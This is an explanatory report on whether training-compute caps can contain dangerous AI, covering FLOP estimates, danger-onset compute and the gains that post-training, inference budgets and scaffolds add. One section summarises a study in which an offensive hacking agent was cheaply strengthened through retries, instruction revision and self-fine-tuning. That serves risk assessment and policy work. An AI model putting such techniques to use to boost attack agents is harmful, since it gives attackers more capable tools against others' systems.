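# How post-training enhancements and inference compute change the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous

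## Training compute and the estimate of where danger begins

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents take very roughly 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP to train. People mostly think about numbers this big in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

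Some proposals for controlling dangerous AI would use a treaty to cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Setting the cap requires an estimate of how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. But a model's abilities don't depend only on training compute. Developers keep improving a model after the main part of its training, through what are called post-training enhancements. Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work for longer, which uses more inference compute, the compute that goes into running a model. Either can give a dangerous ability to a model trained under the cap. The size of these effects determines how low the cap would have to be, and perhaps whether a cap on training compute can work at all.

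### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, adjustable numbers that training tunes so that the model gets better at predicting text. The text comes in tokens, chunks of about three-quarters of an English word on average. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the usual approximation for training compute C is

C = 6ND

To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations per parameter. In training it must then go back through the network and work out how each parameter should change, at a cost of about 4 more. That is where the 6 comes from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

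6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, bases many of its public estimates of training compute on parameter counts and dataset sizes. It estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train.

Running the finished model skips the backward step, so inference takes about 2N FLOP per token. If the 70-billion-parameter model reads and writes 100 million tokens, the length of several hundred novels, it uses 2 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8, or 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about 1/450,000 of the compute used to train it. To use as much compute in inference as in training, the model would have to process three tokens for every token in its training data, or 45 trillion in all. Even heavy use by one person on one hard task falls far short of this, but a company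 with a billion users reaches it once each of them has used 45,000 tokens.

Both formulas are rough, and they leave out the extra computation needed to relate the tokens of a very long text to each other. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N should count only the active parameters.

### Why cap this number

An inspector can calculate training compute before the run starts, either from the planned number of parameters and amount of text or from how many chips the developer will use and for how many weeks. A treaty could in principle limit something closer to the harm, such as scores on tests of dangerous skills, but a model can't be tested until it exists, and by then somebody may have stolen it or put it to use.

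Large runs are also expensive and hard to hide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that the training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and the largest data centers are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million US homes. Data centers of that size take about two years to build, so there are few sites to watch for runs near the frontier. But as hardware expands, more sites can complete a run of any fixed number of FLOP. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center could complete more than 20 training runs a month at the scale of GPT-4, which had been OpenAI's flagship less than three years earlier.

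The case for a cap depends most of all on the link between compute and capability. For years that link was tight enough for Epoch AI to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when the developer published too little about how it trained the model. Epoch AI fits a curve of benchmark score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads the missing figure off the curve. To check the method, it left out models with known compute and tried to recover their figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0, which is decent accuracy for a quantity that varies over several orders of magnitude.

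However, Epoch AI fitted the curve only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because newer methods get more capability out of each FLOP. It also did not apply the curve to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use a lot of inference compute to think before they answer, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

### How large the largest runs are

The largest training run in Epoch AI's public data is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares it with some better-known models.

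| Model | Year of release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 |

These are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI grades the entries in its main database by how far off they might be, from a factor of 3 for the best to 10 for the middle grade and 30 for the speculative ones.

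Grok 4, the model with the largest known training compute, came out in July 2025. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the record would now be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A lab may well have trained a model that large without disclosing it, since labs treat training compute as a trade secret. The largest known run is therefore only a lower bound on the largest actual run.

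Anthropic's recent disclosure points the other way, though. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The figure includes post-training, as backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions that used more, and guessed about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January 2027.

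According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold above which California's and New York's AI laws treat a model as a frontier model. Conversely, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, but assessments did not put it markedly ahead of smaller models like GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

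### From pretraining to use

The formula C = 6ND describes pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of data. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it is awkward to use for specific tasks.

In post-training, which comes next, developers train the model further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (distillation). They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights (parameters) and consumes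 FLOP, but a cap on pretraining alone would not count it. This omission hardly mattered while post-training used little compute compared with pretraining, but that has changed. In an analysis of why GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, Epoch AI found that compute for training models to reason had grown much faster than pretraining compute.

Once the model is deployed, its weights normally stay fixed, so a cap on any kind of training no longer applies, but its abilities can still grow. A scaffold, software around the model, lets it plan, keep notes, call tools, check its work and act over many steps. A user can also pay for longer reasoning, repeated attempts at the same problem, or many copies working at once.

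Labs also use a lot of compute outside any particular model's training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Within research and development, most of the 2024 compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. So even a cap that counted all post-training would probably leave most of a lab's compute free, including the compute for experiments, which labs use to find algorithms that get more capability from each FLOP.

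### Danger-onset compute and the danger distribution

Danger-onset compute is the smallest training compute at which a given dangerous capability appears, for given methods and a given inference budget. It can't be estimated until all three are specified. The capability might be guiding a novice through making a pathogen or running a large cyberattack without human help, and the training compute at which each appears could differ by orders of magnitude. The methods include everything from the training algorithm to the scaffold. The inference budget is the compute a user may spend on the task.

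Nobody knows danger-onset compute precisely, so it is natural to estimate it with a probability distribution, here called the danger distribution. F(c) is the probability that danger-onset compute, C*, is at most c. F rises with c, from close to 0 for tiny models to close to 1 for enormous ones. To set a cap on training compute, policymakers decide what probability they can accept that danger begins at or below the cap, then find the c at which F(c) equals that probability.

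Suppose, for illustration, that the base-10 logarithm of C* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 1. The median estimate of C* is then 10^27 FLOP, and there is about a two-thirds chance that C* is within a factor of ten of that.

| Accepted probability that danger lies below the cap | Cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 5% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 5.2 × 10^25 |
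| 50% | 1.0 × 10^27 |

On this curve, there is a 16% probability that danger begins below a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Greater uncertainty alone can lower the cap considerably. If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1 and the center is unchanged, the 5% cap drops to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

Here, a 5% probability means a 5% chance that some model under the cap could have the capability, given the stated methods and budget. A catastrophe would also require someone to train that model and then misuse it or lose control of it.

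Forecasters have drawn related curves to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Epoch AI's Direct Approach puts an upper bound on that compute using scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute grows. Epoch compares the approach to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast from biological anchors. A model could become dangerous well before it is transformative, so these estimates are only a loose guide to where danger begins. A cap on training compute also depends on the low end of the curve, where an upper bound helps least.

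### The same pretraining, different capabilities

The hard part of the definition is "under stated methods", because a change in methods can make the same pretrained model go from harmless to dangerous with no additional pretraining. Kaplan's article contains what may be the clearest public numbers on this. It compares pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text straight after pretraining (lower is better), with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many capability tests.

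OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost exactly the same pretraining loss, 0.904, and o3's is barely lower at 0.902. 机器之心 reports their capability scores as 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet share a loss of 0.279 and scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the capability tests did not all use the same settings, so these comparisons call for some caution. Still, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large, given that Epoch AI finds the best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year on its version of the index.

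None of these scores measures danger directly, but suppose a dangerous capability arrived at a score of 140. GPT-4o would lack it and o1 would have it, and a cap on pretraining compute could hardly block o1 without also blocking GPT-4o. An estimate of danger-onset compute based on GPT-4o and its methods would then be too high for anyone who knew how to make o1. Expressing the size of that error in FLOP requires converting the improvement into training compute. The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as the enhancement does.

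## Converting an enhancement into an equivalent amount of training compute

Let f(C) be the score that a model pretrained with C FLOP gets on some test without any enhancement. Add the enhancement to the same model and test it again. If it now does as well as an unenhanced model pretrained with C′ FLOP, its new score equals f(C′). The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is

CEG = C′ / C

If an enhanced model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches an unenhanced one trained with 5 × 10^24, the enhancement has a CEG of 5.

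The same ratio shows how far an enhancement moves a danger threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability corresponds to a certain score, and unenhanced models first reach that score at C* FLOP. An enhanced model trained with C FLOP performs like an unenhanced one trained with CEG × C. It reaches the dangerous score when CEG × C = C*, that is, when

C = C* / CEG

Suppose C* is 10^26 FLOP and the gain is 10. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP, less than half of what GPT-4 took, then performs as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP, so it has the capability. The enhancement therefore lowers the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. A cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which was half the old threshold, is five times the new one.

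The case for compute caps relies on the caps being hard to get around. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that cutting training compute to stay under a cap generally produces a weaker model, but only if the architecture and training algorithm stay the same.

The formula assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. Often it isn't.

### The first estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the measure so that they could compare improvements reported in different units. There is no obvious way to weigh ten extra points on a math test against a lower error in predicting text, but one can ask how much training compute each is worth. They sorted enhancements into five classes:

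- Tools: teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine or a web browser.
- Prompting: changing the text the model receives, for example by adding solved examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning (a "chain of thought").
- Scaffolding: programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution choice: generating many answers and picking one to submit.
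- Data: producing better material for fine-tuning.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reports no new experiments and estimates the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of enhancements from results in other papers. Most of its estimates are lower bounds, found by taking a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it, then dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. In one case, OpenAI had a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters write 100 answers to each math word problem, and a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge answers picked the best. This beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned to answer directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG is more than 26.

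Where they couldn't find such a pair, they estimated the equivalent compute by fitting a curve. For example, OpenAI later improved the judging model by training it on whether each step of a solution was right, instead of only the final answer, and the score rose by about 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher with the old kind of judge. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

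The table gives a representative selection.

| Enhancement | CEG | One-off cost (share of pretraining compute) | Running cost (multiple of ordinary inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | > 20 on facts, math and questions about dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting: solved examples in the prompt | > 26 on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding test; lower elsewhere | none | 5 to 50 |
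| Chain of thought | > 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| LATS: an agent that searches through many attempts | > 10 on coding | none | 80 |
| Verification: a judge picks from 100 answers | > 26 on math | 0.05% | 200 |
| Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | about 5 on science and engineering; > 67 on math | 10% | 1 |
| Orca: fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
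| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on human examples and preferences | > 3,900 at following instructions; > 130 on some other language tests; none on many | 0.31% | 1 |

Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Inference compute varied much more, but even the highest amounts are small next to pretraining compute for one person running one task. At 200 times the usual inference compute, the 100-million-token job would use about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP on the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section, less than a two-thousandth of the model's training compute. Far more people can afford this than can afford to pretrain the model.

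The estimates of individual gains are less reliable than the cost estimates. When several pairs of models gave different gains on one test, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method looks good. The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT comes from asking people which answers they preferred, and InstructGPT was trained to produce answers people prefer.

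An appendix to the same paper gives the clearest correction, which is to the chain-of-thought figure. The original estimate used Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. Scaling up to that model therefore improved performance less than it should have, which made chain of thought look equivalent to more compute than it was. With newer Anthropic models of 52 and 175 billion parameters, chain of thought was equivalent to 1.2 to 2 times the training compute on seven of eight tests, although these tests were also less mathematical. These figures are for prompting alone. For models trained to reason at length, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a gain of around 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

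Applying such figures today also risks counting a gain twice. Most of the enhancements in the table were new in 2020 to 2023, and several are now standard in chatbots. An estimate of danger-onset compute based on recently released models already includes the gains from following instructions and reasoning step by step. Only enhancements that the estimate left out should lower it further.

### Effective compute

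A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by its CEG. This is the amount of compute that an older reference method would have needed to get the same performance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts three times the compute combined with a threefold improvement in algorithms as a ninefold "effective scaleup".

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, worked out a formal version. They asked how many FLOP a model in Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match any given model. Within a family, a capability score P rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

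P = w log C + b

Here w is the slope and b the starting level for the reference family. Turning this around gives the effective compute of any other model with score P:

log C_eff = (P − b) / w

Suppose the reference family gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and a new model scores 5 points above the family's trend line at the same compute. The new model's effective compute is then 10^(5/10), or about 3.2, times its actual compute.

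Effective compute is closer to what a regulator cares about than raw FLOP, but it is known only after someone has tested the model. It also has to either leave out the inference budget or assume a fixed one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) leaves it out, and treats two models with equal effective training compute as different cases if one has more inference compute available.

An enhancement's CEG can depend heavily on the reference method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) considers a series of increasingly large models built on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, each using only some of its parameters for each token. The CEG of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, an older type of network, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. The study was about pretraining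 methods, but the same problem applies to anything done after pretraining, so a threshold in effective FLOP means little without a stated reference method.

### Different tests, different gains

The same enhancement can have a very different compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on different tests. Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion parameters, beat a GPT-3 model with 20 times its training compute on facts and arithmetic. Its CEG was about 7 on another set of questions and about 1, meaning no gain, on translation, even though it could call a translation system. RETRO, a method that lets a model look up similar passages while it predicts text, had a CEG of 43 on one set of Wikipedia articles and almost no gain on two other datasets.

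*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from thousands of models to estimate the score that the best post-trained models reach at each amount of pretraining compute, then compares it with the scores of models straight out of pretraining. The two were fairly close on MMLU-Pro, a test that depends heavily on knowledge, but post-training made a large difference on hard math problems and on following instructions.

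Inference compute has similarly uneven effects. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), letting models use more tokens brings substantial gains, but their size varies sharply between benchmarks. A small gain doesn't rule out a larger one with a different scaffold or different tools.

### Gains that change with the size of the model

If the gain depends on scale, dividing C* by a measured CEG gives the wrong threshold. In the earlier example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP, the gain might be 10 for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP but only 3.2 for one trained with 10^25. With the enhancement, the smaller model would then perform like an unenhanced one trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little. The enhanced threshold is the training compute that, multiplied by the gain at that scale, equals 10^26 FLOP. If the gain changes smoothly between the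 two points, this threshold is about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, where the gain is about 4.6. The correct divisor is therefore the gain at the enhanced threshold, but nobody knows in advance where that threshold is.

Many enhancements seem to help larger models more. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. Ruan and colleagues found that the benefit of chain of thought grew markedly with scale, while the further benefit of sampling five chains of thought and combining their answers grew much less. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the best math scores of newly released models rose mainly at the high end of pretraining compute, with little sign of improvement at lower compute. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues point out that learning from a stronger model can't help the largest models, because they have no stronger model to learn from.

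A method's compute-equivalent gain can change greatly over several orders of magnitude of scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and Transformers and found that the LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 levels of compute gave a factor of about 77. A gain measured on small models could therefore badly understate the gain from the same method at the frontier.

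### Flat curves and untested compute

Finding C′ means reading the curve backwards, from a score to an amount of compute. This is unreliable where the curve is flat, because a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. Zhang and colleagues found that the best post-trained scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On a simple S-curve where ten times more compute raises the score from 50% to 73%, an enhancement that adds two correct answers on a 100-question test has a CEG of 1.2 if it raises the score from 50% to 52%, but 13 if it raises the score from 97% to 99%.

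The bottom of the curve is just as flat, and going from 1% to 3% also counts as a gain of 13. This is a problem for estimates of danger, because nearly all models will score near the bottom on a test of something they can't yet do. A couple of lucky answers could then move the estimated threshold by an order of magnitude.

The curve may not even rise steadily. When Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained models adjacent in compute, the one with more compute scored lower between 27% and 36% of the time, depending on the test. A similar problem affected the eighth chain-of-thought test. Chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, but because that model had done worse than the smaller one, the formula gave a gain of 0.05, as if chain of thought were equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 20.

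Extrapolation can make these estimates unreliable. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 400 for LATS on a question-answering test from two data points, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For Minerva with majority voting, where the model submits its most common answer, a straight-line fit on hard math problems gave 1,200,000. They thought some of these figures were implausibly high. Even for the smallest PaLM model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained with about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, matching a gain of 1,200,000 through pretraining would take 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, around 90 times as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text to support pretraining many orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4, and that using synthetic data would probably change the curve. A gain that large is best read as more than pretraining can deliver.

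Even small extrapolations are sensitive to the slopes of the curves. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pretraining algorithms became 3,360 times more efficient by 2023, relative to an LSTM. When they changed the difference between the slopes of the LSTM and Transformer curves by 25% in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. Interpolating between tested models can also mislead. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a new way of encoding each token's position in the text, notes that straight lines between widely spaced models overstate the gain. The true error curve flattens as compute grows, so it lies below the line between two tested points, and the unenhanced model needs less compute to reach a given error than the line suggests.

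### Capabilities that pretraining alone doesn't reach

Some enhancements let a model do things that no unenhanced model does at any tested size. One example from Davidson and colleagues is a chemistry agent built on GPT-4, which could search the web, read laboratory equipment manuals, run code and send instructions to a liquid-handling robot. It synthesized several substances. A language model that only produces text can't operate a robot, however much compute went into its pretraining. There is therefore no C′ to divide by C, and the CEG is undefined, so Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many of the scaffolds they surveyed.

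Whether an enhancement has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can depend on how long the unenhanced model may think. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train student models to do without a scaffold what a teacher model did with one. Students the same size as the teacher performed worse than the scaffolded teacher, but larger students and longer chains of thought narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, under an assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search can solve problems that a model limited to short reasoning can't, whatever its weights.

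When the CEG is undefined, C* is not finite, so dividing it by the CEG is meaningless. One then has to estimate danger-onset compute for the model and its scaffold together. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs on the same tasks, which would give a gain relative to the simpler agent. This works as long as everyone keeps track of which agent was the reference.

### From math and coding to biology and cyberattacks

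None of the gains in Davidson and colleagues' table comes from a test of hacking or of making pathogens. Whether the enhancements would bring similar gains on those tasks depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated. Ruan and colleagues analyzed the benchmark scores of 77 pretrained models and found that a single factor, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. This is better evidence for predictions based on pretraining, which improves almost all abilities at once, than for predictions about enhancements, which often improve only one.

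There is a stronger case for applying measured gains to cyberattacks. Much of the work is programming, and in Ruan and colleagues' analysis, coding scores weighed heavily in predicting how well a model would perform as an agent on multi-step tasks. An attacker can also check whether an exploit works by running it, and Epoch AI expects reasoning training to keep helping most on tasks where answers are easy to verify. A gain measured on coding is therefore a reasonable first guess for the gain on hacking, though it could easily be off by an order of magnitude.

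A CEG measured on math would probably overstate what the same post-training does for biology. Guiding a novice through making a pathogen takes a lot of specialized knowledge, and a mistake in a protocol may show up only after days in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training adds least on tasks that depend on knowledge. Between the oldest and newest models in their data, the best score they estimated for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on hard math, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. They held the number of parameters fixed, not the compute, so longer pretraining may explain part of the rise. Tools can offset this, because a model that can search the literature can rely less on what it learned in training, and Toolformer's CEG on factual questions was above 20.

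Measuring the gain directly would mean giving the same biology or hacking test to models across a wide range of training compute, with and without the enhancement. Anthropic has done part of this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full new assessment if a model's results on automated tests in risk-relevant domains had improved by the equivalent of four times the effective compute. For fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities, the trigger was six calendar months' worth of accumulated improvements, because the company had no metric for estimating their effect more precisely.

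## Scaffolding and tools around an unchanged model

A cap on training compute doesn't cover scaffolding, because scaffolding leaves the model's weights unchanged. A scaffold, which many recent papers call a "harness", is ordinary software that a few programmers can write and share with anyone.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

On its own, a language model only reads and produces text, so it can't open a file or run a program. A scaffold is software that lets it do these things. The scaffold's opening instructions list the available actions and the format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The nonprofit METR (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, does much of its testing with ReAct, a scaffold that does little more than this.

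For example, a user might give an agent the code for an online shop and ask it to fix a bug that sometimes gives customers the same discount twice. The model writes a plan to reproduce the bug, find the code responsible, change it and run the tests. It then writes a command to search the code for "discount". The scaffold runs the search and adds the output, a list of three files, to the conversation. On its next turn, the model processes the list and writes a command to open the file most likely to contain the bug. A few turns later, it writes a change to the code.

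Next, the model requests a test run. Two of the forty tests fail because the change has also removed the discount from orders that include a gift card. The error messages are now part of the text the model reads, so it can work out what went wrong and revise the change. All the tests then pass. The model writes that it has finished, and the scaffold ends the loop, as it would also have done at a preset limit on steps or tokens. A hacking agent works the same way, except that success means getting into a system.

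Real tasks take more steps. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the Chinese model Qwen3.7-Max on real bug reports in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line. The model took 44 steps per bug on average. It wrote about 19,000 tokens but read 770,000, because the scaffold resends the history at every step.

### What tools add and what the loop adds

Tools let a model do things that it does unreliably, or not at all, by predicting text alone. A short Python program does exact arithmetic, a search engine finds facts the model never learned, and running code shows whether it works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that models with web search and biology software could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from high-level instructions alone, but still struggled to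 design the whole plasmid.

The loop lets the model act on what the tools return. The model can notice a mistake and try something else, and it can keep notes to handle tasks that involve more text than it can take in at once. Error recovery matters more the longer the task is. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it catches and fixes half its mistakes, that rises to 61%.

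A better scaffold can help even when the tools stay the same. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had an AI system improve the scaffold of a small model that answered questions by searching twice for relevant passages. One question depended on an article about George Litto, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used its second search to repeat the question and never found the article in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for the name that had turned up in the first search. It found the article 125 times, and the model answered correctly 122 times.

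Adding components to a scaffold doesn't always improve performance. Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and had two strong models write whole programs from scratch. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files raised the two models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Helper agents designed for this kind of task raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. Automatically shortening the interaction history lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9, probably because it removed requirements that the model needed later. All the components together added 7.4 and 6.2 points, less than the combined gains from the two best components.

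### METR's early measurement with GPT-4

In *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, METR (2024) compared how much GPT-4 improved with METR's own scaffolding and with OpenAI's further training. It used 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers, questions that required web browsing, and two very easy hacking challenges. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and by that point extra tokens had stopped helping.

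| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 straight after pretraining, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 as of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same model with better prompts, more tools and a judge that picks the best of eight possible actions at each step | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's training added about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Those improvements included fine-tuning as well as scaffolding, because METR used a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on almost 9,000 human ratings as the judge.

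METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently for agent work, though it expected that substantial room for improvement remained. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model. METR had left out several obvious techniques and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so that model's 5% was probably too low and the estimated gain from OpenAI's training too high.

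### Improving a hacking agent for $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines what an attacker could do with very little compute. The attacker had eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36, and no help from outside experts or stronger models. The attacker could try five kinds of improvement: making more attempts, allowing more steps per attempt, revising the task instructions after a failure, having the model redesign its own workflow, and fine-tuning the model on its own successes, which is the only one of the five that changes its weights.

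The agent used an openly available 32-billion-parameter model and was tested on 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. Before any improvements, it solved 58% on a single attempt. The best approach within the budget was to revise the instructions after each failure, which raised this by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above roughly 81%. This worked better than simply trying again.

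Part of the gain comes from counting a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts works. That is fair when an attacker can check each attempt and start over, as with a program on their own computer, but less fair for a live system that locks an account after a few wrong passwords. Puzzles for high school students are also weak evidence about serious attacks. Still, the compute budget was tiny, since even at full speed an H100 would perform only about 3 × 10^19 operations in eight hours, less than a millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

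### How much the choice of scaffold matters now

Newer comparisons of scaffolds find effects ranging from very large to almost none. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, AISI compared the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold anyone had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A good scaffold was worth at least one generation of models on this test, because historically even the newest model in a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent.

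*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports some even larger gaps from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking. On a small version of SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Using the same leaderboard's data, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that changing the scaffold could, in the strongest cases, cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. Danger-onset compute assumes a fixed inference budget, and a cheaper scaffold lets an attacker do more within that budget.

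Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller differences. They ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, the open-source OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code. They also repeated runs with the same model and scaffold, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On 45 hard bugs, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. METR's 2026 comparison likewise found no clear benefit from specialized products. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 did, if anything, slightly worse in OpenAI's Codex than in one of METR's general scaffolds.

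These results are compatible if most popular scaffolds are now decent and the huge gaps come mainly from scaffolds that are a poor fit for the model or test. Liu and Han cite a case in which one scaffold scored 19% with a minimal connection to the test and 73% with a full one. In their own data, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points on one model, apparently because it didn't let the model continue answers that had hit a length limit. On another model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard bugs.

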